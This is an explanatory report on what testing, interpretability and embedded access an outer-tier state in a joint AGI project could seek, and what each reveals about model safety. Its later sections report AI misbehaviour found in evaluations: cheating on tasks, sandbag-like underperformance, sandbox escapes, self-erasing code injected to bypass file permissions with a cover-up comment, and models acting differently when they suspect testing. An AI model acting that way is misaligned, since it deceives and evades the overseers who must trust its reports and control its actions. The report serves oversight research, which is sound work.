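# Safety research access for states that join a joint AGI project without the right to train its models

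## What is an outer-tier state in a joint AGI project, and what access could it ask for?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do. A joint AGI project would be one that several governments sponsor and oversee together. No such project exists, but researchers have published a number of designs for one since 2023. In several of these designs, a small core controls the building of the models, and a wider circle of states gives up building rival models in exchange for some of the benefits. States in the wider circle would live with the consequences of systems they did not help build. The published designs mostly leave open whether these states could test the systems, study how they work inside, or send scientists to work within the project, and so judge its safety for themselves.

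An outer-tier state is attached to a joint AGI project, by membership or a looser agreement, but has no right to train or modify the project's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A core member takes part in developing the models and in the main decisions. A state with training rights may take part in training the project's models or use the project's methods to train others. During training, computers run a model on huge amounts of data and adjust the billions of numbers inside it, called weights, step by step so that its outputs improve. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and also alter it, for example by training it a little further (fine-tuning) to remove its safeguards.

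Governments' agreements so far cover testing AI, not building it together. On 9 November 2026, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration alongside companies that included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". Seven weeks earlier, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The most detailed design for a joint project puts the United States at its centre, but the United States was rejecting any push to regulate at the time, according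 to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

### "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes the design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He models it on Intelsat, the body that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to own and manage a global satellite communications system. MacAskill calls the note work in progress, expects many of its specifics to be wrong and has no current plan to take it further. It is still worth reading closely because it ends with a draft treaty in plain English, and a treaty has to specify what each party gets.

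The founding members would be the intelligence-sharing Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that matter to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AGI. Other governments and large companies could join later by buying equity and accepting the rules, but only countries would vote. MacAskill would invite China on these terms, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely.

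A country that never joins can still be "in good standing". It must verifiably not have tried to train a model above a set amount of computation without the project's permission (10^27 operations in the draft, a figure the project could change), and it must not have attacked member countries. A state could therefore hold any of three positions:

| | Founding member | Later member | Non-member in good standing |
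| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it gives | Money or in-kind contributions; no frontier training without approval | The same, by buying equity | No frontier training without permission; no cyberattacks or other aggression |
| What it receives | Profits, votes, frontier chips, access to data-centre kill switches, a piece of the encrypted weights | Profits, votes, frontier chips | A small share of profits, paid use of some models, trade in AI products, promises to respect its sovereignty |
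| Right to test or inspect models | None stated | None stated | None stated |

The line between core and outer tier is slightly blurred here, since even the founders would pay companies to do the training. But the founders would host the data centres and hold the pieces of the weights, so they are the core tier. Later members would have a vote but no role in development, and non-members would have neither, so both belong to the outer tier.

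A non-member may buy use of only those models that the project has chosen to open up. It would use them through an API, which lets a customer send inputs and get outputs back while the model stays on the developer's computers. A state that wanted to know whether a model was safe to release could therefore examine it only after its release, and it could never examine models that the project kept for its own use.

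The draft gives no one outside the founding group a right to test a model or inspect the project. The preamble defines "safe" partly in terms of extensive testing to minimise the risk of losing control of AGI, but it doesn't name a tester. AI development must follow a responsible scaling policy (rules that tie further development to safety measures) agreed by a two-thirds majority, but no clause covers who checks that the developers keep to it. The draft provides for oversight of AI training only when a member wants to train a large model of its own. The member must then let the project verify that the model will not be able to automate AI research in any meaningful way. Even the founders' special powers, the kill switches and the pieces of the weights, let them stop the project but not study what it has built.

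This is probably an omission, not a considered refusal. Somebody would have to do the "extensive" testing, and MacAskill may not have got as far as saying who. But members of the original Intelsat did get technical access. They received satellite service, returns on their capital and a chance at contracts, and Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) records that they also had free access to all inventions, technical data and information. The AGI version keeps the profits and votes but drops the technical information, perhaps because sharing it would help competitors more. European governments had considered a rival satellite system and concluded that their technology was not up to it, so the United States risked little by sharing its technology. But details of how a frontier model works could be much of what a competitor needs.

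### Other designs, and the doubt about model access

Other proposals also separate those who build AI from those who benefit from it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a consortium with the sole right to develop advanced AI, whose signatories would enforce a ban on all other such work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, modelled on the Joint Strike Fighter, the multinational F-35 programme. The US government would get first access to the advanced capabilities, and allies would get limited access.

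Two papers from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, start from risk rather than membership. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, sorted AI systems into four levels. Systems on the third level, with high but tolerable risks, could be developed and run only in an international joint lab. Nobody could develop systems on the fourth until better safeguards existed. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), in *A Joint International AI Lab*, compared such a lab with a domestic "AGI Manhattan Project", looked to Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, for operating rules, and considered how to stop sensitive information from leaking. The containment laboratory is a good model for secrecy but an awkward one for outside scientists, because it admits few people and under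 strict rules. The 2024 scheme would use "the best available science" to determine how risky a given system is, so it matters a good deal to a state outside the lab whose scientists make that assessment.

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers several different ideas. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, which its member states fund and govern together. The policy researcher Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, used the phrase for a coalition of companies and countries that would start small and grow steadily. An essay from the London think tank Chatham House, written around 2024, instead describes an international body for safety research, which need not build its own models and could broker researchers' access to the companies' best ones. It would need structured access, meaning controlled use of a model through an interface that permits certain operations without handing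 over the weights. It would also need the training data and other material on each model's design and operation. This proposal comes closest to what an outer-tier state would want, because many governments could pool their scientists and bargain for access as one. Chatham House concedes that such a body would probably not control the most capable systems and would depend on what the developers passed on. Even when a company published a safety concern, outsiders would learn of it late.

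Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, had already put that doubt more sharply. They examined four institutions, including an "AI Safety Project", a large international collaboration with its own computing power and engineers that would obtain models by agreement with leading developers. They warned that a participant might copy the weights illegally, collect enough of the model's outputs to train an imitation, or learn enough about the architecture and training process to rebuild the model. Because these assets are so valuable to the companies, they thought adequate access might be hard to negotiate. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the time, so they presumably knew roughly what the companies would want to protect.

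They also suggested remedies: restrict the membership, keep information in separate compartments, structure the access, and review results internally. Some research needs little access. Outsiders can write evaluations and do red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) through an API. Work on a model's internals needs the weights and architecture, but may not need the latest and most sensitive models. Chatham House makes the same suggestion. Using older or less sensitive models is a sensible compromise for science in general, but it suits an outer-tier state poorly because the state's question is usually about a particular model that the core is about to release or has just put to work. Results from last year's model apply to the new one only if the two are similar in the relevant respects, and whether they are is part of what the state wants to find out.

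### Why not trust the core's reports?

An outer-tier state gives up training frontier models. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" could feasibly produce such models without relying on anyone else's project, and that doing so is essential to those states' sovereignty and national security. If that is right, a state that stops frontier training loses both the models and the people who learn how models fail by training them. It then has to get that knowledge second-hand. If the blueprint is too optimistic, the state gives up less but is just as exposed to the risks of advanced AI. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point out that the worst risks cross borders, so governments may be unable to keep their own citizens safe without cooperating with others.

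The core would also be writing the reports on models from which it stood to gain money and power. MacAskill's design guards against bad faith with kill switches and divided weights, in case the United States takes full control of the data centres after AGI arrives. If close allies want that sort of protection against one another, an outer-tier state has little reason to rely on documents alone.

Some faults would also hurt outsiders more than insiders. The draft treaty would have the project's members constrain the principles they train into the AI so that it is not loyal to any single country or person. If a model had a hidden loyalty to the founding group as a whole, the founders would have the least reason to look for it. An outer-tier state's scientists could at least try to find it. But examining a model would not let them check the draft's separate promise that nobody will use AI to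 violate another country's sovereignty, because that depends on what governments do with the model.

An outer-tier state's own scientists are most useful where its interests differ from those of the inner states: on hidden loyalties, on how much danger to accept for the sake of speed, and on findings the inner states would prefer to keep to themselves. The case for sending them is weaker on the risk of losing control of an AI system, where the interests of inner and outer states largely coincide. None of the nine founding governments wants a catastrophe, and one of them, the United Kingdom, already has a government body that tests frontier models, the AI Security Institute (AISI). A small country might do well to let the British do this work, provided they published what they found. Every additional group of visitors is also another possible leak, and Forethought lists weaker information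 security among the disadvantages of involving more countries.

### Three things to ask for

Safety research access is access to models, records or staff that lets outsiders judge safety, rather than use the models or build more of them. An outer-tier state could ask for three forms of it, each placing a different burden on the project.

The most modest request is for a right of evaluation, which would let the state's scientists run their own tests on a model, preferably before the project decides whether to release it. They might test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it deceives its operators when it has something to gain. The value of this right would depend heavily on its terms, such as which version of the model the scientists get, for how long, with or without its safeguards, and whether they may publish. Tests can also reveal more when the testers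 can see more of the model. This is the easiest request for the core to grant, because testers can do much of the work through an API.

Interpretability access goes further. Interpretability researchers try to work out from a model's internals what it represents and why it acts as it does. They need activations, the internal values a model computes while processing a particular input, and for some methods they also need the weights. This access could be valuable because a model can behave well in a test and badly elsewhere, and its internals might reveal this when its answers do not. It is difficult to grant because the weights are what the core most wants to protect.

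Finally, the state could ask for embedded assessment, in which its scientists work inside the project with something like an employee's access to systems, staff and records. They might learn things that a finished model does not show, such as whether the developers ran their tests as they reported them, what went wrong during training, and whom the staff told. Ho and colleagues and Chatham House both worried that a separate safety institute would draw researchers away from the developers, where they understand the systems best. Embedding scientists in the project would avoid that problem, but it would also continually expose the core's methods to foreign governments.

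None of the three amounts to training rights, but the separation is incomplete. Some tests involve fine-tuning the model, which is a form of training, and a scientist who has spent a year inside the project goes home knowing how the project does things.

### Assurance and influence

Access directly gives a state knowledge, which can support assurance without bringing influence. Assurance is justified confidence that a claim about safety is true, and a state's own scientists can provide it or show that the claim does not deserve it. Influence is the ability to change what the project does. Under the draft treaty, a state could easily have one without the other. If a non-member in good standing won the right to test, and its scientists found a model concealing what it could do, its government would have strong grounds for alarm but no vote on deployment. A later member would have a vote on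 deployment but could base it only on the project's own account.

The gap is partly deliberate. The core idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give countries other than the United States meaningful influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. Under that plan, even the other founders would have little say over most of what happened, since the United States alone would hold a majority of the votes.

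Money is another possible source of influence. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a version of a CERN for AI in which countries raise their investments step by step and can withhold the next payment if they have doubts about safety. A later member of MacAskill's project could do the same, because it would buy its equity in stages. A non-member in good standing has no payment to withhold, because the project reserves equity for it without asking for investment. It could take a bad finding to a friendly founder and hope to change a vote. Or it could threaten to resume training frontier models, but it would risk losing its good standing, along with the trade and model access it had stopped training to obtain.

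## What can outside scientists learn by testing a model?

A state that won the right to evaluate models would want to draw conclusions about safety from the test results, for example that a model could not help an amateur make a biological weapon or would not deceive its operators. Reaching such a conclusion takes several steps, and an error at any of them can make a dangerous model look safe.

### The steps of an evaluation

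Evaluators start with the claim and choose tasks relevant to it. They then try to get the model to perform as well as it can on those tasks, which they call elicitation. They may reword the instructions, give the model tools, let it try many times, or build scaffolding, which is software that runs the model in a loop so it can plan, act and check its work. Finally, they score the results and infer from the scores whether the claim would hold outside the test, where the tasks and users will differ.

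METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, went through these steps with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, partly to find out whether the model could fully automate AI research (METR 2026). It gave the model a set of software tasks and tried to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

The model often cheated, which made its results hard to score. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, and at more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The higher estimate is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400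 hours.

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but this conclusion relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. A state that distrusted OpenAI's scores would have had little evidence except a very wide range.

### Capability and disposition

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone pushes it hard, such as whether it can write working malware. A disposition test measures what the model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it would secretly favour one government over another. METR concentrated on capability in its work on GPT-5.6 Sol because it thinks capability is the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. An outer-tier state might reasonably put more weight on disposition, since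 even a model of modest ability would be dangerous to it if the model were secretly loyal to the core.

Dispositions are harder to test, because the model has to act as it would in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes how a government team attempted this by building a simulated setting and varying the scenarios, for instance by changing how much autonomy the model had and whether it faced replacement. None of the tested models could reliably tell records of the simulation from records of real deployment. The study's stated limits are its range of scenarios and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2.

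Barnett and Thiergart (2024) are more pessimistic in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They discuss "honeypots", situations in which a model could do harm and apparently get away with it. If a model does harm in a honeypot, testers learn that something is wrong with it. But a model that behaves well may have good intentions or may have recognised the trap, so Barnett and Thiergart conclude that honeypots can never give robust evidence of good intentions. Good behaviour across many realistic settings is presumably still some evidence, but it is hard to say how much.

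### Why finding nothing does not show that nothing is there

When a model completes a task, outside scientists learn that it can do the task, but a failure has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, the evaluators may have used a poor prompt or the wrong tools, or the model may have refused because of its safety training. It may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

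Poor elicitation alone can make a test greatly underestimate what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart cite GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of software flaw) in a standard security test. After another team built better scaffolding around the same model, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Anyone who had relied on the first result would have thought the model nearly harmless in this respect. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the model's limit.

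Failing to find some of a model's abilities matters more for some risks than for others. To judge the risk of misuse, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than an attacker could. A team that can fine-tune a version without safeguards has a real advantage over a criminal who has only the public product. It would lose much of that advantage if the weights leaked, and a hostile intelligence service might match it even without a leak. Evaluators have no similar standard for judging the risk of a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out. A state's scientists could therefore be more confident in saying that amateurs will not get a weapon out of a model than in saying that the model could not escape its developers' control.

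A clean result for one model also doesn't carry over to the next. AISI describes outside evaluations as a snapshot of one system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. Barnett and Thiergart point out that dangerous abilities could appear at the same time as the milder "precursor" abilities that developers hope will come first and give some warning.

### How reassuring is a clean result?

Two calculations give a feel for the sizes involved. All the figures in them are illustrative.

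Suppose a state's scientists send a model 3,000 requests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1%, or roughly three divided by the number of trials. If the project's model handles a billion requests a day, a 0.1% failure rate would mean a million failures a day. This is the highest rate that fits the evidence reasonably well, and the true rate could be far lower or even zero. But to lower the bound to one failure a day, the scientists would need about three billion trials without a failure.

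The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the requests are a random sample of those the model will receive in use, that the scorers notice every failure, and that the model behaves the same way in the test as elsewhere. Real tests depart from these assumptions. Evaluators usually pick difficult requests on purpose, so a clean record may be more reassuring than the bound implies. It may also be less reassuring, because attackers search for the requests that fail.

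The other calculation concerns a flaw that a model either has or lacks, such as a hidden loyalty. Suppose the scientists think before testing that there is a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, and that their tests raise a false alarm on 5% of sound models. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the flaw and 900 would not. If the tests catch 60% of flaws, 40 flawed models and 855 sound ones will pass, so the chance that a model has the flaw after a clean result is 40 in 895, or about 4.5%. If the tests catch only 20%, 80 flawed models will pass with the 855 sound ones, and the chance is about 8.6%, only slightly below the original 10%.

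A clean result would bring the chance of a flaw below 1% only if the tests caught roughly 92% of flaws. An alarm would change the estimate much more, raising the chance from 10% to about 57% with the better tests and to about 31% even with the worse ones.

This calculation assumes that the prior chance and both error rates are known, and that the tests return a single verdict. In practice the catch rate is the hardest of these to estimate, particularly for a kind of flaw nobody has seen before. Two governments could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model is safe, because one thinks the tests catch most flaws and the other doesn't.

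### What raises the catch rate

A "helpful-only" version of the model, without the safety training that teaches it to refuse, is probably the most useful addition to plain black-box access. When an ordinary model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, testers cannot tell whether it could. The helpful-only version lets them find out. The model's underlying ability matters because safeguards fail. Every system that AISI examined over two years of testing remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

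Developers now supply such versions. OpenAI gave METR both a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the final one, and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. Reading it can help testers tell a refusal or a deliberate failure from a real inability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes giving outside testers a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both.

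Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, which means training it briefly on examples of the dangerous task, and then test it again. If a little training brings out a skill that prompting did not, someone who stole the weights could bring it out too. Fine-tuning may also defeat sandbagging. But evaluators need examples to train on, and as Barnett and Thiergart observe, nobody has examples of a type of attack that humans have not yet invented.

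Background information helps testers decide where to look. If they know which hazardous subjects the training data covered and how the developer ran its own tests, they can concentrate on those subjects and look for what the developer missed. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls access to such information "outside-the-box" access and argues that serious audits need it, along with access to a model's internals.

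At the time, outside auditors of the leading closed models mostly sent queries and read the answers, with limited documentation. Casper and colleagues compared this to judging software without being able to read or change its code. They objected that a model has too many possible inputs to sample properly, and that testers could not examine the model separately from its filters. A developer who knew the tests could also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

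Developers have partly addressed the complaint about filters by now giving some evaluators versions of the model without them. The other two objections still stand. The first calculation shows that more queries do not solve the problem of rare failures, and an outer-tier state would have particular reason to keep its test questions secret from the core.

### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, turned these ingredients into a taxonomy. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time to do the work, and combine them into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. They intended the levels to specify what "appropriate" access means in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which does not define the term closely. They do not list the safety claims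 each level would support, but their descriptions imply something like the last column here.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What a state's scientists could claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training, visible reasoning, and filters that testers can switch off | Outline of training topics, standing instructions, safeguards and their measured performance, the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | "The model can do this." "This attack gets past the safeguards." "We found no obvious way to make it do that." |
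| AL2 | Adds grey-box tools: fine-tuning on the testers' data, the probabilities of outputs, filter responses | Adds a detailed account of how the developer tested the model, and its settings in use | At least 20 business days | "It failed at this task even after we trained it on examples." "It is very unlikely to give this particular answer to this question." |
| AL3 | Adds white-box tools: all activations, more flexible fine-tuning, direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | "The developer's published results match its internal reports." "We searched the internals for signs of this flaw and found none." |

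The probabilities available at AL2 help a little with the problem of rare failures. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so testers who can see these numbers can calculate how likely a given dangerous answer is without waiting for the model to produce it, but only if they have thought of that answer in advance. Charnock and colleagues also class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues had counted it as a white-box tool, so a treaty that promised "grey-box access" would need to specify what that included.

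No access level is enough to show that a model is incapable of something. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as giving basic assurance, and expect evaluators at that level to find mostly obvious vulnerabilities. They think companies can already provide AL2. AL3 was still experimental when they wrote in January 2026. To their knowledge, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

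A non-member in good standing under MacAskill's draft treaty would have less access than even AL1 provides, because it could only buy access to models already on sale. Its scientists would repeatedly run into the safeguards, and limits on the number of requests might keep them from running enough trials to draw statistical conclusions.

Access to the model, information about it, and time to test it are poor substitutes for one another. If testers can only send queries, a complete description of the training data may not help them find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A thousand pages of internal reports are of little use to a team that has four days.

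### How much time evaluators get

Four days is close to the time some outside evaluators get. Charnock and colleagues found that AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They argue that with one to three weeks, evaluators can run their existing tests but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks.

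miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists other cases, compiled with an AI model's help. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 took three weeks. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Apollo gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. In April, the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5.

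By September 2026, METR and AISI had less time than in those earlier cases. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, half what the code recommends. AISI did not get the model before its release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra around that time.

METR used its ten days to run three sets of tasks, including one in open-ended research and one in conceptual argument. These supplemented its main evidence, most of which came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This is a useful second opinion from experienced people, but it is based largely on the developer's evidence. An outer-tier state that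 wanted independent evidence would need more time or a narrower question.

Longer tests can also delay a release, and if the developer keeps changing the model in the meantime, the evaluators may report on a version that nobody will use. A joint project with few serious rivals would presumably be under less pressure to hurry than a company, so the state might find it easier to get 20 days. If the core thought it was in a race, the state would probably face the same time pressure that AISI and Apollo have faced.

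### What black-box tests have found

Limited tests have nonetheless found real hazards. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. A description of a model may differ from the product, but an auditor who queries the model sees how it behaves. Because the paper defends black-box access as a minimum, it conflicts less with Casper and colleagues than the titles suggest.

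*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI's pre-deployment evaluations have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI made some of its most striking findings by accident. In one cyber test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. During a routine evaluation, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity.

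The AISI teams set out to measure hacking skill and found misbehavior, so a capability test can also reveal a model's dispositions. A log of a model breaking out of its sandbox also leaves less doubt than the alarms in the calculation above, which left a 43% chance that nothing was wrong, and a state could show the log to other governments.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt cheating and concealment partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks traditional pre-deployment tests can't check for this, because checking requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

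## What does access to a model's internals add?

Evaluators ask for a model's internals mainly because of evaluation awareness, which more tests of the same kind cannot correct for.

### What awareness does to test results

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The researchers edited that reasoning and counted how often the model took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about possibly being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. The starting rates presumably differ because the researchers could remove these passages only where o3 had written them, and insert them only where it had not. An ordinary customer could not repeat the experiment, since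 a standard API does not let users rewrite a model's reasoning.

This method works only if the model writes down its suspicions. Anthropic looked for unwritten suspicions in Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the first half of 2026, using a tool that turns activations into text. In simulated conversations that probed for misbehaviour, the tool found unexpressed awareness in 6.5% of the model's turns, while the model expressed awareness in only 0.8%. As a control, Anthropic ran the tool on about 2,700 turns of its own staff's coding work and found signs of awareness in seven, or roughly 0.3%. So the tool was not finding suspicion everywhere, although Anthropic warned that false readings might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

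One simulated user, a customer of a fictional darknet shop, asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and its written reasoning was about the dangers of nuclear proliferation. But the text decoded from its activations included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". A tester who saw only the refusal and the reasoning would have seen no hint of this.

Newer models may be better at recognising tests and less likely to say so. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Awareness shaped a choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and then 43% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic derives these shares from readings of the models'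 internals across whole transcripts, so they are not comparable with the 6.5% for Mythos Preview, which counts single turns. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A foreign government would need that estimate to correct the test results.

A member state could not safely assume that models always behave better in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated aim was right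 or wrong. A model that misunderstands a test can apparently fail it for reasons that have little to do with safety.

Claude Fable 5.2 reacted quite differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a test on which the model often cheated and added one line saying that the test was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered it only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it shows that evaluators can learn something about a model's awareness just by changing a prompt. They cannot use prompting to find out how a model would behave if it had no suspicion at all that it was being tested.

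### How the methods work

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, which pass through a series of layers. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. Each list is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Some directions in this space correspond to recognisable concepts, and researchers look for them in several ways.

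A probe measures how strongly a concept is present. To build one for evaluation awareness, Anthropic generated pairs of prompts that described the same situation, one of which framed it as a test. Averaging the activations for each group and subtracting gives a direction:

*v* = mean(*h* for test prompts) − mean(*h* for matched prompts)

For a new activation *h*, the product *h* · *v* is large when *h* points in the same direction as *v*. A large product suggests that the model represents its situation as a test. The calculation needs only activations, and it cannot show whether the model acts on this representation.

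Steering tests whether a vector *v* in the model's activations affects its behaviour. While the model runs, researchers replace an activation *h* with *h* − *αv*, where *α* sets the strength, and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic steered Mythos Preview at about a tenth of the typical size of an activation, which was roughly the most it could apply before the outputs became strange. It also steered with unrelated vectors, such as one derived from sentences about trains arriving and leaving, to check that disturbing the model was not enough to produce the effect.

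Researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break activations down into a few "features" from a large dictionary. They work out what each feature means by reading the texts that activate it most. This can reveal concepts that nobody thought to build a probe for, but the dictionary may leave out other concepts.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool that produces text. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small, where *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one, so the description has to carry information about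 the original. The finished pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries to make the text readable.

The methods make different demands on a developer, and a treaty that promised "access to internals" would have to distinguish them.

| Method | What testers do | What they need |
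| --- | --- | --- |
| Editing the reasoning | Add or remove a thought and let the model continue | The raw reasoning and the ability to replace it |
| Probe | Measure how strongly a concept is present | Activations on prompts of their choice |
| Steering | Suppress or strengthen a concept | The ability to change activations as the model runs |
| Sparse autoencoder | Break activations down into features | Activations on a large body of text |
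| Natural language autoencoder | Turn activations into descriptions | Activations to use one; the weights to build one |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model on a few correct answers | A way to fine-tune it, and the correct answers |
| Data search | Look for the source of a behaviour | The training data |

An outer-tier state could use a developer's natural language autoencoder without holding the weights, but it would have to trust a tool the developer built.

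### What developers have found with them

The clearest gain so far is evidence about whether a model did something on purpose. An early version of Mythos Preview lacked permission to edit certain files, so it injected code into a configuration file to get around this. The code erased itself after running, and the model added a comment with an innocent explanation. Text decoded from its activations described the deletion as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

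In another case, a database search accidentally returned the answer to the model's task, which it had been told not to read. Anthropic found no worrying features active when the model wrote the search, but features associated with cheating became active once it had the answer. The model then widened the margin of error on its submission to avoid looking suspicious.

A careful reader could have guessed much of this from the logs. The model had called its workaround "sneaky" and reasoned openly about how precise its answer should be to look plausible. Its internals mostly supported a suspicion that its behaviour had already raised. This evidence is still useful to a state that must persuade other governments, because without it the developer could blame the incident on a harmless bug. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless actions, and that its internals indicated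 it was aware at the time that they were transgressive.

Steering produced more reassuring evidence. When Anthropic used it to suppress evaluation awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse, but its rates of deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. This at least weakens the suspicion that the model avoids the worst kinds of behaviour in honeypots only because it recognises them as tests. Ordinary honeypots could not provide this evidence, however many were run.

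How much the steering result weakens the evidence from tests depends on whether the steering removed the model's awareness of being tested, and on why that awareness had restrained the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two readings Anthropic gave of a similar result for that model. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Or wondering whether a request is a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder in real life, and the steering had only disabled a safeguard.

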